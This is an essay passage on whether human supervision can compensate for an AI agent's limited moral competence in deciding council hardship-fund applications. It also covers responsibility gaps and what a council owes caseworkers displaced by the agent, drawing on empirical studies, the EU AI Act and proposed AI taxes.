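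## Whether human supervision can stand in for the machine's competence

A council whose agent fails these tests can still use it by having a caseworker approve every decision, giving the agent a smaller job, or letting it decide ordinary applications and refer the hard ones to people. The competence requirement applies only to highly autonomous machines, so lowering the agent's autonomy is a legitimate way to avoid it. But the council needs to check that the arrangement does lower the agent's autonomy, because putting a caseworker's name on the letters doesn't make an incompetent agent safer if it still makes the decisions in practice.

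### Approval by a caseworker

*Humans in the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology report on AI in public benefits, recommends involving people in individual decisions. If a caseworker reads each file and decides for herself, the AI agent only advises her, so it has little autonomy and the requirement of moral competence does not apply to it. But if she approves whatever the agent recommends, the agent is deciding the applications and needs as much moral competence as it would without her.

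The council's wish to save money makes the second outcome more likely. Twelve caseworkers who share 10,000 applications a year can spend nearly two hours on each. One person approving them all would have about ten minutes for each. She would also be looking for rare mistakes, since an agent that mishandles 40 unusual cases a year does so in one file out of 250.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how advice from a chatbot affects people who do similar work. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps, and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked unaided got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, so that each caseworker's "chatbot" was right between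 53 and 100 per cent of the time.

The chatbots' suggestions helped on average, and caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. But on the 35 questions that allowed a comparison, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 points from the 38 per cent that caseworkers achieved alone. On the easiest questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and on hard questions they scored only 65 per cent even when every suggestion was correct. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04).

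The fund's caseworkers handle 80 per cent of unusual cases properly by themselves, so for them these cases are more like the study's easy questions than its hard ones. If a wrong recommendation also cut their accuracy by two-thirds, they would get only about 27 per cent right when the agent was wrong. They would then mishandle about 29 of the 40 cases the agent gets wrong, compared with 10 of all 50 without the agent. The true number could be much lower than 29, because the study's participants typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question and advise claimants on many programmes, while the officials who decide claims have more training in the rules. Still, the council can't assume that its caseworkers will catch a mistake just because they would not have made it themselves.

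Supervisors may also fail to correct unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those participants still followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair system's.

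The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants each preferred people of their own nationality, and they could override the system's advice to favor them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

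Other research is more encouraging. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount contrary information. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic work from their own field, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

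An organisation can make supervision better or worse. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studied staff who oversaw a profiling algorithm in Polish job centres and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how well they could oversee it. A caseworker who has to explain every override to her manager, but no approvals, will soon learn to approve the algorithm's results.

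Expertise does not guarantee that people will speak up either. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they did not dispute the mistake because their captains thought the Vincennes's advanced defence system had given its crew information they lacked.

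The council could test its supervisors by hiding known mistakes among the agent's recommendations and counting how many they catch. To match the caseworkers' own record on unusual cases, the supervisors would have to correct 30 of the agent's 40 mistakes without overturning any of its good decisions. Having each caseworker write down her decision before seeing the agent's might help, but it would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers the exact wording of the relevant policy so that they can check the advice. They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for questions as consequential as eligibility.

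### Narrower duties

Fixing in advance which decisions the agent may make also lowers its autonomy. The council could let it pay applicants who meet every written condition, and leave every refusal, exception and request for documents to caseworkers.

This restriction would work well in the three difficult cases described at the start. Each of those applications fails a written condition, so it would go to a caseworker even if the agent did not recognize that anything in it mattered morally.

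Some dangers would still get through. A woman with a complete application might ask for the money to go into an account her violent husband controls. A man with no savings might write that none of it will matter after the weekend, and the agent would pay him promptly and do nothing else. The council could catch cases like the second by sending a caseworker every application with anything in the comments box, but if most applicants write something, caseworkers would be reading most of the files again.

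Restricting the agent's work removes the need for moral competence only to the extent that the remaining work contains no morally charged cases, and even making payments involves a few. Still, an agent that can only make payments needs much less competence than one that can also refuse them, and its mistakes are less likely to leave someone without food. If the agent handles routine work well and unusual cases badly, restricting it to payments is probably the council's safest way to use it.

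### Referral of hard cases

Under a referral rule, the agent still decides most applications alone and must also judge which ones are hard enough to pass to a human. The earlier calculation shows how good it would have to be at this.

The agent makes 199 routine errors a year, and by itself mishandles 80 per cent of the 50 unusual cases. Caseworkers mishandle 20 per cent. Let *r* be the share of unusual cases that the agent recognises and refers, and suppose that caseworkers handle those as well as before, that the agent does no better or worse than usual on the rest, and that it refers no routine cases by mistake. With each unusual failure counting as 20 routine errors, the total is:

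199 + 20 × [50*r* × 0.2 + 50(1 − *r*) × 0.8] = 999 − 600*r*

The caseworkers' own total was 598, which the agent matches when *r* = 401/600, or about 67 per cent.

| Unusual cases referred | Mishandled by caseworkers | Mishandled by the agent | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 999 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 699 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 13.2 | 597 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 519 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 399 |

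An agent that spots half of the unusual cases is therefore still worse than the caseworkers. To match them, it must notice that something is wrong in about 34 files out of 50, though it can't handle most of those itself. Noticing what matters morally is part of moral competence, so referral spares the agent only from deciding what to do, and it still needs moral competence to decide which files to refer.

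Referral reduces the competence the agent needs. It could recognise that asking the woman for bank statements might be dangerous without knowing what the council should accept instead. Referral also suits current language models fairly well, since they seem better at listing moral considerations, at least when someone asks for them, than at weighing them.

The figure of 67 per cent is also optimistic, because it assumes that the agent handles a fifth of the unreferred cases properly, although it will probably mishandle any case that it fails to recognise as unusual. If it mishandles all of the unreferred cases, it has to refer 75 per cent. At worst, it would refer only the 10 cases that it would have handled properly anyway. The caseworkers would mishandle two of those, the agent would mishandle the other 40, and the total would rise to 1,039, which is worse than with no referrals.

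The agent might instead refer too many applications. If it passed on a tenth of the routine ones as well as 34 unusual ones, caseworkers would receive about 1,030 files, and only one in 30 would be unusual. People who see that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine used in the 1980s, grew so used to harmless error messages that she ignored them and failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient.

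Caseworkers could also get worse at hard cases when they no longer see ordinary ones for comparison. If their failure rate on referred cases doubled to 40 per cent, even an agent that referred every unusual case would leave a total of 599 failures, just above the caseworkers' original 598.

Matching that total would not be enough. At 67 per cent, the agent and the caseworkers together would mishandle about 20 unusual cases a year, twice as many as the caseworkers did alone. The total looks acceptable only because routine applicants gain. If people in unusual cases are entitled to treatment about as good as a competent caseworker would give, the agent has to refer nearly all of those cases.

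### The European Union's oversight duty

If the council were in the European Union, human supervision would be a legal duty as well as a precaution. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on "high-risk" systems. In the European Commission's published examples, a system is high-risk if it decides whether someone gets a benefit, or if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler or flags applications for a person to investigate. A tool that only works out which official should assess an application is not. Approval and referral would therefore leave the hardship agent high-risk, but narrowing its duties far enough could take it out of that category.

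Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the oversight duty, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
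- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

A stop button would halt the hardship agent, but it would not make hungry applicants safe, so the council would also need caseworkers ready to take over. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one despite a warning, so the duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A supplier can explain automation bias to caseworkers, but the council decides how much time they have for each file.

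The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The new date covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess eligibility for benefits (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). High-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

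Catching mistakes is only one purpose of laws that require human oversight. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, explains that oversight also puts people who can be held accountable in charge of systems that cannot be. Even a supervisor who rarely improves a decision might be useful if she can be held accountable for it.

### The responsibility gap

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if she contributed to it, had some control over it, could have known it might happen, and acted freely. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that computers increasingly undermine these conditions. The less people can control a machine or intervene in what it does, the less fair it is to hold them responsible for its behaviour. The machine cannot be responsible either, so there is a responsibility gap.

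Sparrow, who argued that machines cannot be moral, had earlier applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime, but Sparrow concluded that nobody is responsible when the aircraft does it. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither intended nor predicted. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose its target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it.

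At the hardship fund, the agent might send the woman who left her husband a letter telling her to ask the bank for the missing statements, and her husband might find her as a result. The language model's developers had never heard of the fund, and the council's managers never saw her file. A caseworker who knew the danger and sent the same letter would deserve severe blame.

This is different from the "problem of many hands", in which several people share the blame and it is hard to say who deserves how much. The Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, and the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a failure to follow up reports of accidents. Several people could have acted differently, so they shared responsibility, though it was hard to divide among them.

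There is also no gap if the council skipped its tests or ignored the results, because that is ordinary negligence. A gap exists only if people took reasonable care and the machine did something that would be blameworthy in a person. Such cases are probably less common than discussions of killer robots suggest, but better testing will not eliminate them.

### Responsibility for what people delegate

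Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people sometimes lack the usual control and knowledge, but argues that whoever delegated the task is still responsible. Delegation makes them responsible because the machine acts in their place and with their authority. Merely setting events in motion is not enough, so someone who starts a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

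Several groups take part in the decision to delegate. Users hand over the task, regulators approve the machine, and engineers set its limits. On Porter's account, the harm the machine causes is attributable to all of them, even if none foresaw it, so others may fairly judge them for it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk it imposed on other people.

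Porter's account can seem harsh on individual users. In one of her examples, a self-driving car asks its passenger, Jacinta, to take over with too little time to react, and then hits a child. It seems excessive to attribute the injury to Jacinta as if she had been driving, since she relied on the regulator's approval. The account is more convincing for the council, which chose to replace twelve trained people and had months to consider the risks to applicants.

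Radanliev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* by comparing AI with older stories and machines, such as the Golem, an artificial protector in Jewish folklore that people could deactivate. He argues that responsibility gaps appear because organisations delegate authority without keeping clear lines of accountability. On this view, modern AI is opaque partly because developers, suppliers and users divide the work so that nobody understands the whole.

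Radanliev's claim that responsibility always remains human depends heavily on his definition of moral agency, so it will not persuade someone who thinks nobody had enough control to be responsible. His distinction between where responsibility lies and whether anyone can enforce it is more useful. The council may be responsible for what happened to the woman, but that does not help her if the council blames its supplier, the supplier blames the model's developer and the developer is in another country. Before the agent handles any applications, the council should publish the name of an official who will answer complaints about it and can reverse its decisions.

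### Bryson's case for machines as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would prevent the problem by keeping machines as tools. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she argues that people can decide, rather than having to discover, whether machines deserve to be moral agents, because people design both the machines and the moral system. She thinks it would be best not to build machines that would qualify. Treating machines as responsible would make it easier for the people who sell or operate them to escape blame. Citizens might, for example, blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when they should blame a politician.

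Bryson compares a robot to a dog or a car. If someone's dog kills a child, the owner may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder. Unexpected behaviour from a complex system does not excuse its designers, since they had a responsibility to watch for it. She also cites principles she helped write for Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Under these principles, humans are the responsible agents, and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is for a car.

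She goes too far when she writes that people have "perfect control" over how a robot is created. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text and often learn what a model will do only by testing it. Her conclusion does not depend on this claim, because dog owners are answerable for their dogs even though they don't have perfect control over them.

Bryson opposes making machines moral agents, but she has no doubt that people can train them to recognise and choose socially acceptable actions. That ability is close to the competence required. The council could therefore treat the agent as a tool, accept all responsibility for it, and still require it to tell a dangerous request for documents from a harmless one.

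### Whether a competent machine would close the gap

A competent agent would harm fewer people, so questions about who is to blame would come up less often. But the gap would still exist, because even an excellent agent could not accept blame or owe anyone an apology. Competence may even make it harder to blame anyone for the harms that remain. On Porter's account, the council is blameworthy if it was negligent or took an unjustified risk, and a council that carefully tested a good agent did neither. If that agent later endangers an applicant, the council has a much better defence than if it had bought a bad one.

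The council can still accept duties that do not depend on fault. It can promise to explain what happened, correct the decision, pay compensation and change how the agent works, much as an employer may have to compensate an injured worker even when nobody was careless. Radanliev's point about enforcement applies here too, since the promise is worth little unless applicants can enforce it.

Fault-free duties do not give the victim someone she can rightly resent for what the agent did to her. Sparrow would consider this gap decisive for weapons. It seems less decisive for the hardship fund, because applicants would hardly choose a service that harmed more of them just so that somebody would be to blame. It is a stronger reason to keep people in charge when the machine is only slightly better than they are, or when the harm is so serious that the victims' families could not accept an answer from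 an institution.

### Whether a responsible owner is enough

Suppose, finally, that the council keeps its incompetent agent but publicly names a responsible official, buys insurance and compensates everyone the agent mistreats. It would then be clear who must answer for the agent, but using it could still be wrong. A haulage firm that sends out a lorry with bad brakes does wrong even if it is fully insured, and a dog's owner may not let it loose in a playground even if she is willing to pay for the injuries.

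Compensation is a poor substitute for the fair hearing applicants are entitled to, because some harm can't be undone and some victims may never claim compensation. By accepting responsibility, the council commits itself to choosing a competent decision-maker, so it can't use that responsibility to excuse choosing an incompetent one.

A responsible owner may be enough where mistakes do little harm and somebody is sure to notice them. If an agent that only posts out blank application forms sends the wrong one, the applicant can ring the council and get another. The agent doesn't need moral competence for that job, provided that applicants can reach the council to get mistakes corrected.

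## Whether displaced workers must be compensated, and other further conditions

Suppose the council finds an agent that passes all its tests and decides hardship applications as well as a competent caseworker would. Applicants would have little to complain about, but the twelve caseworkers would still lose their jobs. Three claims about what the council owes them are easy to confuse:

- Deploying the agent is wrong unless the council compensates the caseworkers.
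- The council owes them compensation, but it may deploy the agent even if it doesn't pay.
- The council owes them nothing special, because displaced workers are entitled only to the support that society gives anyone who loses a job.

The differences matter if the council starts using the agent without compensating the caseworkers. If compensation is a condition of deployment, the council must switch the agent off until it pays. If compensation is only a debt, the council may keep using the agent while the caseworkers demand their money. If the caseworkers are entitled only to general support, they should apply for the same benefits and training as everyone else.

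### What the council gains and the caseworkers lose

Each caseworker earns 50,000 a year, so the twelve cost 600,000. The agent costs 150,000 a year, which saves the council 450,000. Suppose that all twelve find other work but earn 25 per cent less. Each then loses 12,500 a year, and together they lose 150,000. Over six years the figures are:

Council's saving: 6 × 450,000 = 2,700,000

Caseworkers' losses: 6 × 150,000 = 900,000

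Left after full compensation: 1,800,000

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Replacing the caseworkers without compensation is not one, because each of them ends up poorer. But it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off, whether or not they pay. If *G* is the total gain and *L* the total loss, the test is *G* > *L*. A total payment of at least *L* but less than *G* can make the change a Pareto improvement, provided that each loser gets back at least what she lost.

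A council that passes the test can afford to pay compensation, so it cannot refuse on the grounds that it lacks the funds. But passing does not entitle it to keep all the money. Kaldor discussed the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which lowered bread prices and landlords' incomes, and thought that economics could not settle whether the landlords should be compensated.

The result depends on how many of the caseworkers find new work and how many the council keeps.

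| | Council's yearly saving | Caseworkers' yearly loss | Left after full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve find work at 25% less | 450,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Four never work again, eight earn 25% less | 450,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Eight never work again, four earn 25% less | 450,000 | 450,000 | 0 |
| Two stay as supervisors, ten earn 25% less | 350,000 | 125,000 | 225,000 |

If nine of them never worked again, their losses would exceed the saving and the change would fail even the Kaldor–Hicks test.

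These figures count only money. If the agent endangered an applicant whom a caseworker would have protected, that applicant would be worse off however much the caseworkers received. The test also treats 12,500 as equally important whoever has it, although a caseworker who lost that much could lose her home, while a city might not notice the loss in its budget. Some caseworkers would also want more than their lost wages to leave a job they liked.

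### How much displaced workers lose

The figure of 25 per cent comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), in which Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed workers in Pennsylvania who had been with their employers for at least six years. Those who left struggling firms lost an average of 25 per cent of their yearly earnings over the long term. Their pay began to fall before they left, and the losses were large even for those who found new jobs in similar firms. Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in serious trouble at the time, so the figure may be too high for a healthy labour market.

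In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter found that American men whose established jobs ended in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 per cent. For twelve caseworkers earning 50,000 each, those losses would total 840,000 and 1.68 million respectively. The council could pay either sum out of six years' savings.

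Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, and traced more than half of their wage losses to the loss of a good match between worker and employer. A caseworker, for example, knows the fund's rules and whom to call at the local refuge, but few other employers would pay for that knowledge. Bertheau and colleagues (2023) compared seven European countries and found that displaced workers' losses were about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden.

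These studies cover job loss in general. Bessen, Goos and colleagues looked at Dutch firms that automated, and found that the firms' existing workers lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay over the next five years. That average includes everyone who stayed, so it probably understates the loss to those who left. This research is mostly about the years before AI agents. If agents replace caseworkers in every council at once, the twelve will be competing with people who have the same experience, and past losses may be a poor guide to theirs.

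Retraining recovers some of the loss. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated in 2005 that a year at a community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. For a caseworker who now earns 37,500, that is about 3,400 to 4,900 a year, or at most two-fifths of what she lost.

The evidence on government programmes is mixed. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition (Common Dreams, 2019). A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a more favourable result. Some officials approved more applications than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck, and he used this to estimate the programme's effect.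 Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. His comparison is more convincing because workers who choose to enter a programme may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers can't see.

The same programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. Those who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, subject to a cap. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. If a council made up the whole difference, a caseworker would have no financial reason to look for a better-paid job. If it paid half (6,250 a year), she would keep that incentive but have less income than before.

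### A condition or a debt

The case for requiring compensation starts from the fact that the council could easily pay it. Its plan would make twelve identifiable people poorer to benefit everyone else in the city, although a third of that benefit would be enough to leave none of the twelve worse off. A council that needs somebody's house for a new road can't take it without compensating the owner. A caseworker could similarly object to a plan that makes her poorer to save the city money when the council could choose one that leaves nobody worse off.

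The comparison with a house is imperfect, because the caseworker owns her labour but not the council's need for it. A strict condition could also hurt people poorer than she is. Suppose the agent would get money to hungry families two weeks sooner, but a legal limit on severance pay prevents the council from compensating its staff in full. If the council therefore may not deploy the agent, the families have to wait because of a dispute between the council and its employees.

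The alternative is to treat compensation as a debt. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She does nothing wrong by breaking in, but she owes the owner for the damage. Likewise, the council might be right to deploy the agent and still owe the caseworkers for their losses.

The hiker is a less helpful comparison for a council that never meant to pay, because she had no time to make arrangements, whereas the council has months and a predictable saving. The philosopher Alexander Brown defends a legal regime in which public agencies may disappoint legitimate expectations for the public good, provided they pay adequate compensation. The sensible course for a council that can afford it is to commit to any compensation it owes before it deploys the agent. The idea of a debt then matters mainly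 when urgent need or a legal obstacle prevents payment in advance.

### What workers may expect

Neither argument shows that the caseworkers have a claim to their jobs or wages. Several philosophers have tried to base such claims on legitimate expectations, which both workers and applicants can have.

John Rawls held that people who do their part in a just system are entitled to what its rules lead them to expect. In 1975, Allen Buchanan raised a difficulty. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible, so new information about how to help the worst off can suddenly make a just system unjust. On Buchanan's reading, expectations formed under the old system then lose their legitimacy too, which would make it impossible to plan a working life. A caseworker might spend years training for hardship work, only for her expectation of a career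 to become illegitimate when a supplier showed that an agent could free more money for the poorest applicants. Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, takes the problem seriously but doubts that it can be attributed to Rawls, who wrote about legitimate expectations only under just institutions.

On Brown's own account, an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if and only if the agency was responsible for creating it after taking on authority over the matter. Legitimacy does not depend on whether the law supports the expectation or whether the thing expected is just. An agency has a prima facie duty (one that stronger reasons can override) to fulfil the expectations it created, including those of public employees.

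An agency can create expectations inadvertently, negligently or on purpose, and three of the caseworkers could be in these different positions:

- The council has renewed one woman's contract every year without comment. On Brown's account, a benefit that an agency simply allows to continue supports expectations only about procedure, such as a warning and a chance to object.
- Another caseworker moved to the city in March to take the job, while managers were already negotiating for the agent and said nothing. Their negligence could make it legitimate for him to expect the job itself.
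- A third has a letter promising no compulsory redundancies before 2030. The council created her expectation deliberately, so it has a duty to keep her on unless it has a strong enough reason not to.

This explains why a broken promise is worse than an unwelcome surprise. But employers could easily avoid such claims, because Brown accepts that people given reasonable warning of change may have no legitimate expectation that things will stay the same. The council could tell all employees once a year that a machine might replace them, which would weaken their claims without leaving them any better prepared. Brown is also writing only about public agencies, so his account would need to be extended before it could apply to a private firm.

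A more basic objection is that nobody is entitled to continued demand for their work. If a baker's customers start to prefer another bakery, they owe him nothing, even if he borrowed money expecting them to stay, because his expectation was only a prediction. This is a good answer to anyone who claims a general right to keep an obsolete job, but a poor one to the woman with the letter, because customers don't usually recruit a baker or promise him ten years of business.

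Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects theories of legitimate expectations. He studies changes in the law, such as climate rules that cost coal miners their jobs, and finds that existing theories tend to either protect people fully from change or leave them to bear their losses. He thinks the right response depends on people's wellbeing and on fairness, and that governments should mainly give people the time and abilities they need to adapt. For the caseworkers, this might mean a year's notice and paid training. Even those without a written promise could claim this, whether or not the council had warned them every year.

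### Machines, trade and ordinary competition

A caseworker who loses her job to the agent may live next door to someone who lost hers when cheap imports closed a furniture factory. If both have children and pay the same rent, it is hard to explain why the caseworker should get 12,500 a year and her neighbor only ordinary benefits. This is the best argument that displaced workers are owed nothing special.

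Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, proposes a way to decide what all displaced workers should get. He does not assume that losing a job to a machine is morally different from losing it to globalisation. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he asks what insurance people would buy in a fair market, where everyone had the same amount to spend and the same choice of policies, and knew the average risk of losing a job but not their own. Since no such market exists, governments have to estimate what people would typically have chosen and provide it through taxes and public services.

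Most people work mainly for the income, so they would insure against losing it, but Parr argues that governments must also offer retraining and create new opportunities for work, not just pay unemployment benefits. He reaches this conclusion without assuming that a job is part of a good life, an assumption that some people reasonably reject. Meier (2024), in *The Future of Work*, starts from human dignity and the capabilities people need for a dignified life, but he too emphasises active social assistance when work becomes scarce.

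Owing displaced workers "nothing special" can therefore still mean owing them a great deal. The claim assumes that adequate support exists, so a council cannot use it as an excuse in a country where benefits barely cover rent. The claim also does not release a council from its promises. The furniture worker may need help as much as the caseworker with the letter, but the council made no such promise to the furniture worker.

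Special help for workers displaced by machines also requires deciding who counts as displaced. *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* found this difficult for farm mechanisation in California, where about 700,000 people did paid farm work each year but most worked fewer than ten days. An adjustment assistance scheme would have had to exclude casual workers or encourage people to do a few days' farm work to qualify.

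Figures for AI have a similar problem. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, about 21 per cent of the total (*US-Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026). In the same months of 2025 they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5 per cent of a much larger total (ConsumerAffairs, *Here's why it's so hard to find a job*, 2025). AI was the most common reason in the first half of 2026 (Financial Express, *US job cuts plunge 40%*, 2026), but economic conditions had overtaken it by October (The Business Times, *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years*, 2026).

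AI accounted for 28 per cent of November's job cuts, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing it. Yet Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) put new claims for unemployment benefits at 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday had reduced them a little. So far, the evidence suggests that AI is displacing particular workers without causing mass unemployment.

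The counts are of announced dismissals rather than completed ones, and an executive may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than poor sales. Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI that does different work. Challenger said in the spring that the money for certain roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the roles, according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*. If compensation depended on the stated reason, employers would have an incentive to give a different one. A company could also drive a rival out of business by using AI, and the rival's staff would lose their jobs even if their own employer had never used it.

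Support for workers in general should therefore depend on what they have lost and what they need, whatever caused the loss. The cause matters more when workers make claims against a particular employer, and the council's records would show quite clearly why the twelve caseworkers left.

### Who should pay

In the hardship case, the council is the obvious candidate to pay compensation, because it decides to dismiss the caseworkers, made any promises they relied on, and receives the saving. Schofield-Georgeson, writing about automation in Australia, proposes raising the redundancy pay that employers owe and extending it to workers in precarious jobs.

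But costs of this kind can discourage employers from hiring. OnLabor's *After Work* describes employer mandates as contributing to a tax on employment, and argues that society should rethink making firms pay for social benefits that need not be tied to a job. If dismissing a caseworker is very expensive, the next council may never hire one. A company that starts with AI agents would have no redundancies to pay for, while an older competitor that had employed people for decades would have a large bill.

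The agent's developer also profits, but the council would pay it at most 150,000 a year, the same amount the caseworkers lose. The developer could compensate them fully only by giving up its entire fee, while the council kept three times as much. The developer also doesn't choose who loses a job. Requiring developers in general to contribute to a public fund is easier to defend, because together they profit from displacement across the whole economy.

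Several American politicians have proposed something like this. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes most of the plans in the table. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model processes.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Large AI companies | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
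| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax | Shares in these companies for Americans |
| Tom Steyer's plan as a candidate for governor of California | AI companies, through a token tax | Guaranteed jobs for people displaced by AI |
| Tax credit by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | The federal government | 30% of employers' AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year |

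The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill from December 2025, would improve tracking of AI-related layoffs and study rapid retraining. OpenAI proposed a tax on automated labour and incentives for firms to keep and retrain their workers, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*.

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would tax AI companies at rates linked to unemployment. Companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of certain revenue, whichever was greater. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues that the tax would help offset a tax break that companies get when they automate a job. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November, so they would still have been at their lowest. Linking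 the rates to national unemployment makes sense for a programme against mass unemployment, but twelve caseworkers in one city can be out of work while the national rate is low.

Critics think such taxes would do more harm than good. Brookings' *Future tax policy* compares taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that technology has never caused a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and recommends better training and unemployment insurance instead. That history is weaker evidence if AI can also do the new jobs that growth creates, but the recommendation is sound either way. The taxes would also be hard to apply. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how anyone would identify one robot or one token for tax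 purposes.

A token tax also falls on uses that displace nobody, such as helping a pupil with homework. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many alternatives, including taxes on windfall profits and on employers who automate. But governments could pay for the support that Parr describes out of ordinary taxation, so the case for helping displaced workers does not depend on finding a good way to tax AI.

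For the hardship fund, it seems fairest to divide responsibility between the council and the state. The council should honour its promises, give proper notice and use part of its saving to help the caseworkers adapt. The state should provide the income support and retraining that anyone who loses a job needs, because it can also reach people whose employers have gone bankrupt.

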